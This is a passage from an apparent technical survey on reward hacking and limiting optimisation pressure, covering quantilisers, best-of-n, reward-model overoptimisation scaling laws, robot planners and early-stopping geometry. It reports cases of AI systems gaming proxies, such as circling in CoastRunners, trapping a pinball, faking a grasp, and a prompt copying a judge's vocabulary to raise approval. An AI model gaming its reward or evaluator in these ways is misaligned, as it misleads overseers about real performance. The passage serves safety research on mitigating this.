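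These bounds also don't cover good actions that the base policy never takes. Marklund and colleagues note that constraining an agent in this way limits the value it can produce as well as the risk. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises KL penalties on similar grounds and proposes penalising large policy gradients instead of restricting the policy's distance from its base. This favours solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the score, and the paper argues that the proxy is more likely to remain accurate there. If so, a policy could move further from its base, but that distance would no longer limit the error.

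## Choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction

The bound that uses the largest ratio depends on the proxy's errors only through their average size on the base distribution. For any limit on that ratio, a quantiliser gets the highest expected score possible. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilisers in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of her 2016 article, describes a quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. This description applies when the base distribution reflects how likely people are to take each action.

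### How a quantiliser chooses

A quantiliser draws an action from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

The cut-off sometimes falls partway through an action's probability. In Gans's three-output example, the hack has a base probability of 0.02 and the good output 0.49. With q = 0.04, the hack fills half of the top fraction and part of the good output's probability fills the remaining 0.02, so the quantiliser returns each half the time.

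Every action above the cut-off gets a new probability of π₀(a)/q, an action that straddles it gets at most that much, and the rest get zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let H(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, or zero if the proxy doesn't overrate it. Let h be the average hidden cost under the base distribution. Since H is never negative, the ratio bound applies with W = 1/q:

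average H under π ≤ h/q.

The expected hidden cost rises at most tenfold with q = 0.1 and at most a hundredfold with q = 0.01. This gives a guarantee for true utility:

average V under π ≥ average U under π − h/q.

One of MIRI's examples is an AI system with the goal of reducing cancer rates, which could plan to give people some other terminal illness. If the base distribution gives that plan a probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 adopts it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, however high it scores. The same limit applies to a plan to build a maximiser and hand over all decisions to it. An agent that accepts any plan with a good enough score has no such limit, because a maximiser would easily reach the required score.

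A developer who can sample from the base distribution can draw N actions, keep the top qN by score and pick one of those at random. The 1/q limit holds exactly, even for small N, because an action a appears Nπ₀(a) times on average and the agent picks each copy with a probability of at most 1/(qN). When qN = 1, this procedure is best-of-n sampling, so best of ten has the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.1. A quantiliser that draws many more than ten actions gets a higher average score within that limit. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.91 for best of ten and approaches 0.95 for the quantiliser as N grows.

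### Why random choice is optimal when the cost is unknown

Suppose a designer knows nothing about which actions have hidden costs, and wants the expected cost to rise by a factor of at most 1/q wherever those costs lie. The agent must then take each action a with probability at most π₀(a)/q. If it took some action more often than that, all the hidden cost might lie on that action, and the expected cost would rise by a factor of more than 1/q.

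Given this limit, the highest expected score comes from giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The result is a quantiliser. It is optimal only in this worst-case sense, and a designer who knows more about the errors may be able to do better.

An agent that always picks the same action has a very weak guarantee against hidden loss. If there are a million equally likely actions and the average hidden loss is 0.001, any one action could have a hidden loss as high as 1,000. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% has an expected hidden loss of at most 0.1. Adding a bonus for typical actions to the score doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still picks the single action with the highest total. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points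 out that when there is a continuum of actions, the possible loss from any rule that always picks the same action is unlimited.

If overrated actions were scattered at random, randomising would achieve nothing. Everitt and colleagues compare randomising to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few particular orders. Shuffling protects against someone who supplies one of those orders.

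### A worked choice of q

Suppose the proxy gives a top score of 1 to 1% of actions that have a true value of 0. It scores all other actions correctly, and their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For any q of at least 0.01, the overrated actions make up a share 0.01/q of the quantiliser's choices. The rest come from the best ordinary actions, so

average V = (1 − 0.01/q) × (1 − (q − 0.01)/1.98).

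As q falls, the first factor falls because overrated actions make up more of the top fraction, while the second rises because the ordinary actions in it are better. The table also shows the results if the overrated actions are worth −10.

| q | True value if overrated actions are worth 0 | True value if they are worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
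| 0.1 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −1.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | −4.50 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −10 |

When the overrated actions are worth 0, the best q is 0.14, and optimisation beats imitation as long as q is above 0.02. In this case, best-of-n sampling peaks at only 0.82, at about n = 10. When the overrated actions are worth −10, the best q is about 0.47, and any q below about 0.22 is worse than not optimising.

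To find the best q, the designer needs to know the average hidden cost h but not which actions carry it. When scores are spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average score of about 1 − q/2. The guaranteed value is then 1 − q/2 − h/q, which is highest at

q = √(2h).

The average hidden cost h is 0.01 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, so the formula gives q = 0.14 and q = 0.47. If h is above 0.5, q is above 1, which means the designer should not optimise this proxy at all.

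Underestimating h does more damage than overestimating it. Suppose h is 0.11 but the designer believes it is 0.01. The quantiliser then gets 0.15, which is worse than the base distribution, instead of 0.54. If h is 0.01 but the designer believes it is 0.11, the quantiliser gets 0.75 instead of 0.87.

### Setting q from test data

One proposal is to set q from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the average error for new actions drawn from the tested distribution. Suppose a tester measures the hidden cost of n random actions, and no action can have a hidden cost above M. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the tester can be 95% confident that

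h ≤ measured average + 1.22 × M/√n.

The table applies q = √(2h) to this upper limit, for a measured average of 0.005.

| Actions tested | Largest possible hidden cost M | Upper limit on h | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

In the last row, a thousand nearly perfect test results justify almost no optimisation, because a few actions could still be far worse than their scores indicate.

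A more elaborate version uses an agent that predicts a probability distribution for the true utility of each policy. Test data put an upper bound on how much probability, on average, these predictions fail to give to the true values. If the agent makes policies up to 1/q times as likely as they are under the base distribution, this bound rises by a similar factor. The agent considers every utility function that remains plausible under the higher bound and chooses the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case utility. As its predictions improve, it optimises harder. The result is often a quantiliser, but if predictions for the highest-scoring policies are too uncertain, the agent avoids those policies altogether.

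### Errors in both directions

The guarantee uses the average amount by which the proxy overrates actions. Suppose the designer knows only that the net average error, in which overrating and underrating cancel out, is at most h. Carey extends Taylor's theorems to this problem and finds that the best strategy depends on how large the errors can be in each direction.

| Limit on the errors | Strategy with the best guarantee |
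|---|---|
| The proxy underrates no action by more than c | Quantilising |
| The proxy overrates no action by more than c | Maximising or imitating |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating |

In the first case, a quantiliser's average true utility is at least its average score minus (h + (1 − q)c)/q. With c = 0 this is the earlier guarantee. Even a small c weakens it considerably, because slight underrating of many ordinary actions can offset severe overrating of a few. With h = 0.01 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, raising c from 0 to 0.05 increases the best q from 0.14 to 0.35 and lowers the guaranteed value from 0.86 to 0.70.

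In the second case, quantilising is never the best choice. The quantiliser might discard all the underrated actions and keep only actions overrated by c. It therefore guarantees only its average score minus c, while a maximiser guarantees the highest score minus c. Imitation guarantees the average base score minus h. If scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 0.1, imitation guarantees 0.4. Maximising guarantees 0.7 if c is 0.3, but only 0.1 if c is 0.9.

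If the proxy's errors have no limit, any departure from the base distribution is risky. A departure makes some actions more likely and others less likely, and the proxy might hugely overrate the first group and hugely underrate the second. These errors could cancel out on the base distribution and still ruin the agent's result.

Measuring overrating separately from underrating restores the simple guarantee, but average overrating may be large. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If ordinary actions cause hidden harm of 10 and hidden benefit of 10 on average, the two cancel out, but a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could cause hidden harm of up to 100 and produce none of the hidden benefit.

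### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey also tried quantilising in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the base distribution. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | True utility | Proxy | What an agent trained on the proxy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reaching the finish quickly | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
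| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | Staying up and moving forward | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

In all three tasks, the quantilisers got a higher true reward than the agents trained to maximise the proxy. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the recordings. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with larger q did not.

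This pattern does not match the theory. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the hidden penalty can lower true utility but never raise it. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the agents learned from a limited number of recordings and imitated them imperfectly. Video Pinball had 380 recordings, so its top 10% contained only 38 games, while Hopper's contained more than 380.

### Choosing among possibly corrupt states

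Everitt and colleagues apply quantilising to their model of corrupt rewards, in which the observed reward is wrong in at most k of n states and the agent doesn't know which. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

1. Suppose m states reach the threshold δ. At most k of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth 0. The others are worth at least δ, so the agent's expected reward is at least δ(1 − k/m) per step.
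2. The authors assume that high rewards are common, so that at least (1 − δ)n states reach the threshold.
3. The regret per step is therefore at most 1 − δ(1 − k/((1 − δ)n)). This is lowest at δ = 1 − √(k/n), where it equals

1 − (1 − √(k/n))².

Regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward, or even the expected true reward, can have regret close to 1.

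In the earlier example with ten states, the state with a reading of 1.0 had a true value of 0.1, and the state with a reading of 0.1 had a true value of 1. An agent that picks at random from the five states with readings of 0.6 or more gets a true value of 0.62 on average. A maximiser gets 0.1, and an agent that ignores the readings and picks at random from all ten states gets 0.55 on average.

Other kinds of randomness may not help. A softmax policy chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated value. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to a state whose measured and true values are both 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state whose measured value is 1 and true value is 0. Softmax gives each of the 99 actions at least as much probability as the good one, so the agent spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent does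 better because it draws from states rather than actions. It chooses each of the two states with equal probability and gets about 0.5. If it drew uniformly from the 100 actions, it would fail as well.

An agent often can't collect rewards by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. Picking at random from the highest-scoring policies is unreliable because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for separate groups of states, each of which gives a different policy an average reward of at least δ. The agent picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy for that state's group. If the groups contain m states in total, regret is again at most 1 − δ(1 − k/m).

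For example, a policy might cycle through four states with rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Its group contains the two rewarding states, and δ is 0.5. If the agent has to travel a long way between rewarding states, δ is much lower and the bound is weak. Everitt and colleagues consider this general agent impractical because it has to estimate the value of every stationary policy.

### The gridworld experiment

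The same paper tests the simpler agent on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Each goal tile is worth 0.9, and each empty tile is worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that learns which actions lead to the most observed reward.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
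|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, Q-learning and the quantilising agents had similar observed rewards, about 0.92, so the observed reward did not show the difference.

An agent that chose evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would average 0.72 with four goal tiles, 0.60 with two and 0.45 with one. The observed results were close to the first two figures, but with one goal tile the quantilising agents did worse than 0.45, especially at the higher thresholds, and the paper does not explain why. Results also varied a lot between runs, because each agent tends to settle on one tile. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.39.

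Everitt and colleagues also discuss the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where driving in circles scored about 20% more than racing normally. They speculate that a quantilising agent might need to give up only about that much of the score to choose from a wide range of winning policies.

### Where to put the cut-off

Quantilising helps only if the top fraction contains enough good actions. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no q below 1 is safe, and the designer needs a better proxy. Similarly, Wang and colleagues write in their survey of reward hacking that reducing optimisation pressure does not fix an unreliable reward signal. Even with a reasonable proxy, the designer can choose q badly. In the worked example, half the choices at q = 0.02 are worthless, while at q = 0.47 most are mediocre.

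An alternative is to choose among all actions whose score is within, say, 10% of the maximum. This excludes mediocre actions, but the cut-off then depends on the highest score. In the worked example, where overrated actions score 1 and are worth 0, the rule gives a true value of 0.86. If those actions scored 2, they would be the only ones within 10% of the maximum, and the true value would be 0. An ordinary quantiliser would choose as before, since it uses only the ranking.

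A designer can make either rule safer by capping the proxy at a level that safe actions easily reach. For example, an agent with wire and tools might get the full score for making one paperclip and nothing extra for making more. Many harmless plans would then score close to the maximum, so a drastic plan could score only slightly higher.

Overrated actions often have the highest scores, but skipping the top-scoring actions gives up some of the score without improving the worst-case guarantee. The guarantee is no better because skipping the top 2% and drawing from the next 2% still makes the chosen actions 50 times as likely as before, the same as a quantiliser with q = 0.02. In the worked example, this gives a true value of 0.98, better than any quantiliser, but only because all the overrated actions are at the very top. If they ranked between 2% and 3% from the top, they would make up half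 the draws, and the true value would be about 0.49.

Skipping the highest-scoring actions makes sense if the designer knows roughly where the errors are, but a designer who knows the full distribution of errors doesn't need randomness. With the power-law errors discussed earlier, expected true utility was highest at a score of about 3, so an agent could pick an action with that score. However, a small mistake about the tail of the error distribution can change the best score a lot.

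### Repeated choices

The 1/q limit applies to one choice. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each a number between 0 and 1, and wants high numbers. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilises each choice separately, both numbers are always above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 draws on average, so any harm these pairs cause can become 64 times as likely. If the agent quantilises the pair as a whole, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely.

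With T separate choices, the limit on the whole sequence is (1/q)^T. For this limit to be 10 over 100 choices, q has to be about 0.977, so the agent can discard only the worst 2.3% of options each time.

If the hidden costs of separate choices simply add up, the total cost still rises by a factor of no more than 1/q. But this assumption can fail badly. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute, with each equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer might record the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, run the result as a program. A system that deliberately wrote a dangerous program would never make any single trade more than twice as likely, so anyone who assumed that costs add up would conclude that it was at most twice as costly as random trading. Quantilising each trade separately by its price would not produce such a program,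 but the example shows that costs do not always add up.

Quantilising whole plans avoids the assumption but is harder. An agent can build a plan one step at a time, choosing each step based on the steps before it, so that the finished plan has the right probability. To do this, it needs a good model of how likely each continuation is.

There is also an exact method for a Markov decision process that the agent already knows. Suppose every state has an unknown penalty of zero or more, and the average penalty under a reference policy is at most h. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and Z₀(s) the share for the reference policy. The best guarantee comes from the policy that maximises

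average reward − h × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

If h is 0.01 and a policy increases the time spent in some state from 0.1% to 2%, the subtracted amount is at least 0.2. With geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the best policy needs to depend only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. A computer can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

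This method still assumes that penalties belong to individual states and add up over time. It covers the trading system only if each state includes the full record of trades, in which case there are more than 2^1,000,000 states.

### What the base distribution has to contain

A quantiliser needs a base distribution in which useful actions are fairly common and harmful ones are very rare. For an ordinary task, human behaviour may satisfy both conditions. But if only one attempt in a million would solve a hard problem, q has to be about one in a million, and the expected harm that the proxy misses can rise a millionfold. Such a quantiliser is roughly as powerful as a maximiser that picks the best of a million random plans, a choice that takes about 20 bits to specify. Some critics have concluded from this comparison that quantilisers offer little beyond restricting what a maximiser can do.

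How the base distribution counts actions also matters, as in the example with 99 routes to the same corrupt state. Suppose it gives every computer program of a certain length the same probability. A dangerous program may have a huge number of trivial variants, which are individually rare but could together fill the top fraction. The limit of 1/q still holds, but the base distribution was already dangerous. A distribution learned from human behaviour avoids this problem as long as the model doesn't make harmful actions much more likely than people do.

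### Related rules in current systems

As of December 2024, the LessWrong entry *Quantilization* described quantilisers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Recent experiments have used a related rule called soft best of n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. A parameter β sets how sharply the probability rises with the score, and a very large β gives ordinary best of n.

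*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this rule on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As n grows, ordinary best-of-n sampling increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With n = 75, the better soft settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting, β = 0.5, lost most of the gain. No single β was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation. It cites *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) among the evidence that this kind of hedging reduces reward hacking in language models.

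Soft best of n protects less than a quantiliser against a single very high score. Suppose 74 of 75 candidates score 0.5 and one overrated candidate scores 1.5. Soft best of n picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × score), so when β is 10 it picks the overrated one 99.7% of the time. A quantiliser that chooses at random from the top 15 picks it 6.7% of the time, however high its score is.

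## Measured peaks in true utility and rules for stopping

The right value for a limit such as q, λ or a KL budget depends on how large the proxy's errors are, which designers rarely know. They can instead measure true utility while they optimise the proxy, and stop where true utility peaks. Asking people often enough to find the peak is expensive, so most studies use a second model in their place.

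### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) defined true utility as the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters.

1. A GPT-3 language model, tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to instructions.
2. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
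4. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The average gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best of n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Each curve rises faster when α is larger and declines earlier when β is larger. Its peak is where its derivative is zero.

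| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the score peaks. With best of n, the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak.

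By the formula given earlier, the KL of best of n is 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The best-of-n curve was chosen from results only up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to existing data.

The best-of-n curve is broad near its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150, but any n from 50 to 500 gives at least 0.97. At n = 60,000, the gain falls to 0.66.

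These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which scored 0.55.

### What moved the peak

As the proxies got larger, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from the fall in β. The distance at which true utility peaks under reinforcement learning depends exponentially on α/β. Raising this ratio from 3 to 4 multiplies the KL at the peak by 7.4, compared with 1.8 for best of n.

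More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a large improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons gave none.

Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, so the larger one did not overoptimise sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less.

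KL is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. In best of n it grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning therefore reached the same proxy score at a much higher KL. A KL limit found with best of n would stop reinforcement learning much too early.

A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL. Like early stopping, it made training settle at a smaller KL, and it also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. This result might depend on the training settings.

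The reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from some methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. The curve fit these measurements with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the α term partly to regressional Goodhart and the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They also use the curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy. If a designer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and α and β stay the same, the final gain rises by βd log k. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely as k increases, because the curve has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so must fail for very short stages.

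### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is an imperfect proxy for people. In a real project, the learned score can differ from the human labels, and the labels can differ from what people want. The experiment covers only the first difference. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If a gold model shared the raters' mistake, its score would keep rising while the robot got no better at grasping.

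The setting was artificial in other ways too. The gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better, whereas people are inconsistent. The proxies and the gold model had the same architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a model and a person. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

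### How much data a divergence budget needs

The 2022 experiment showed that more comparisons helped, but not how a designer should adjust the KL budget to the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive an answer from a simple model. The true utilities of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. After M comparisons and with a KL budget of K, the average gain in true utility is at most

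σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit σ√(2K) has the same form as the KL bound derived earlier. The other limit comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The agent has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives only average quality in expectation. At best, the agent can choose the top one of about 2pM draws.

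Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data limit is 3.3σ, which corresponds to a KL of 5.3. With a million, the limit is 4.4σ, which corresponds to a KL of 9.9. A hundredfold increase in data raises the largest possible gain by only about a third.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). Since the KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1, n should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The exact rate is uncertain, because their proof that such gains are achievable uses log(p√(2M)) instead.

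They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M, so the data barely distinguish the first two. The trend persisted when they made about a third of the labels wrong.

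The experiment supports the predicted size of the peak more directly than the advice about the budget, because the fits concern the highest gain, not the KL at which it occurred. The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why they would then fall. In the construction that achieves these gains, the proxy is the average true utility given the data, so optimising it harder never makes the expected result worse.

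### Training, selection and prompt search

Designers can also optimise a proxy through prompt search, which means rewriting the instructions a language model receives. Wahi compares prompt search with training and selection in the five-output model described earlier, where average true reward starts at 0.31. He represents training by exponential reweighting, and prompt search by a rule that can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only up to a limit.

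With the proxy that overrates two rare outputs, reweighting raises true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Prompt search ends at 0.60, because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on the worst output. But with the proxy that overrates a common output, prompt search lowers true reward to 0.04. A method with a limited range is safe only if the proxy's errors fall outside that range. These rules are simple stand-ins for real methods, so the figures don't show which method is safest in practice.

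Wahi also reports that, in a working system, a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's vocabulary. But the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Combining methods makes a KL budget harder to apply. If a designer optimises a prompt and then uses best of n, the usual best-of-n formula gives the KL divergence from the model with the new prompt, not the original prompt. The designer can't get the total divergence by adding the divergences from the two steps, so has to measure it directly.

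### Robots that plan against a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured true utility in simulated robots. Each robot starts with a "cloned" policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, a planner makes 256 noisy variants of the policy's next 20 actions and scores them with a reward model learned from comparisons. It then averages the variants by exponential reweighting, where a smaller λ means a harder search, and the robot carries out the first action of the averaged sequence.

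The table shows the average true return. Cheetah and Hopper are walking robots, each with 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search (λ = 3) | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
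| Hard search (λ = 0.01) | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Hard search failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs when the reward model was trained on human labels, even though this model had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons, at 97%. The labeller could not rank 55 of the 300 pairs, and these seem to have mattered most, since a planner has to choose between plans that look similar. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

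The shape of the curve depended on the task. For the two walking robots, true return rose at first and then fell, with peaks near d = 1.2 and d = 1.0. In the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start, while in a window-opening task it rose throughout. In the drawer task, the initial slope became positive at about 1,200 labels.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict any of this. The drawer model with 500 labels was 88% accurate, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own variants, and that correlation sets the initial slope.

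### How much search is safe

Bakshi and Bose also prove how hard a planner should search when it knows only the size of its errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error across the plans under consideration, with true return on the same scale as the scores. By the chi-squared bound derived earlier, the planner is certain to gain at least

gain in average score − σ√χ².

Their theorem gives the weights that make this guaranteed gain as large as possible.

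- If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally.
- Otherwise, it should give each plan a weight of max(0, (score − c)/λ), where c makes the weights average one, and choose λ so that λ√χ² = σ.

At that point, increasing √χ² by one more unit would raise the average score by only σ, which is the most the error could take away.

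Suppose five plans score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and σ is 1. The best weights give the plans scoring 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 12%, 33% and 54%, which guarantees a gain of about 0.37. Always picking the plan that scores 4 guarantees no gain, because its score could be 2 too high and the others 0.5 too low, which would make it only average. If σ were 1.41 or more, the planner should not search at all.

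Picking the top plan becomes riskier as the number of plans N grows, because √χ² is then √(N − 1). With 256 plans, the top score must be 16σ above the average to guarantee any gain, but if scores are normally distributed, the expected top score is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the average.

A designer still has to find σ. Disagreement among five reward models underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose instead have someone rank the two variants in each of 100 pairs from the planner, and they measure the share s of pairs on which the reward model agrees. They estimate the correlation between score and true return as ρ = sin(π(s − ½)), and set σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. For s = 0.75, ρ is 0.71. If s is 0.5 or less, the planner does not search.

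When the researchers ranked the pairs by true return, this rule gave 840 and 852 in the two drawer columns and 959 for the plate, and the robot succeeded in every run. With human labels, the rule never selected search. This was too conservative in the window task, where searching helps, and it gave only 357 for Cheetah, below both gentle search and the cloned policy.

The theorem covers only the choice among plans at one moment. Hard search worsened results on Hopper even with the true reward, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and the robot falls later. Better data was the most effective remedy for the drawer. When half of the 500 labels were for situations that the planner itself had reached, hard search scored 834 instead of 504.

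### Policies as points and rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why true utility often rises before it falls, for agents with finitely many states and actions. A policy's occupancy measure is a list with one number for each combination of state and action, so each policy is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and deterministic policies are its corners.

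A reward function is also a list with one number per state and action. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of the products of matching entries in the policy's list and the reward function's list, so each reward function defines a direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The angle between two such directions, measured within the polytope, shows how much the reward functions disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

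Suppose an agent starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it travels in a straight line. If the angle between proxy and true reward is less than 90°, true reward rises too. Eventually the agent reaches a face and has to slide along it. This still raises the proxy, but the new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward.

In two dimensions, suppose this angle is 45° and both directions have length one. The agent first moves 2 units along the proxy direction, which adds 2 to the proxy and 1.41 to true reward. It then meets a wall that turns it by 60°, away from the true reward direction. Each further unit adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.26 from true reward. After 3 more units, the proxy has gained 3.5 and true reward only 0.64.

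A wall does not always do harm, since if the same wall turned the agent towards the true reward, each unit of distance would add 0.97 to that reward. A decline is more likely when the proxy and true reward are further apart. It also becomes more likely with each turn, because the proxy then rises more slowly per unit of distance.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward declines in gridworlds, randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped environments. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results, counting drops of any size. It tended to peak later when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real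 proxies fail.

### Early stopping with an angle bound

The geometry leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows only that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Moving from policy A to policy B might lower true reward exactly when

(proxy gain from A to B)/(distance from A to B) < sin θ × (length of the proxy direction).

When the agent raises the proxy as fast as possible, the left side never increases along its path, so the designer can stop the agent the first time the left side falls below the right. In the two-dimensional example, the threshold is sin 45° = 0.71. The proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance on the straight stretch and by 0.5 along the wall, so the agent should stop when it reaches the wall. This is like the planner's rule, which is also to stop when another unit of distance adds too little to the score.

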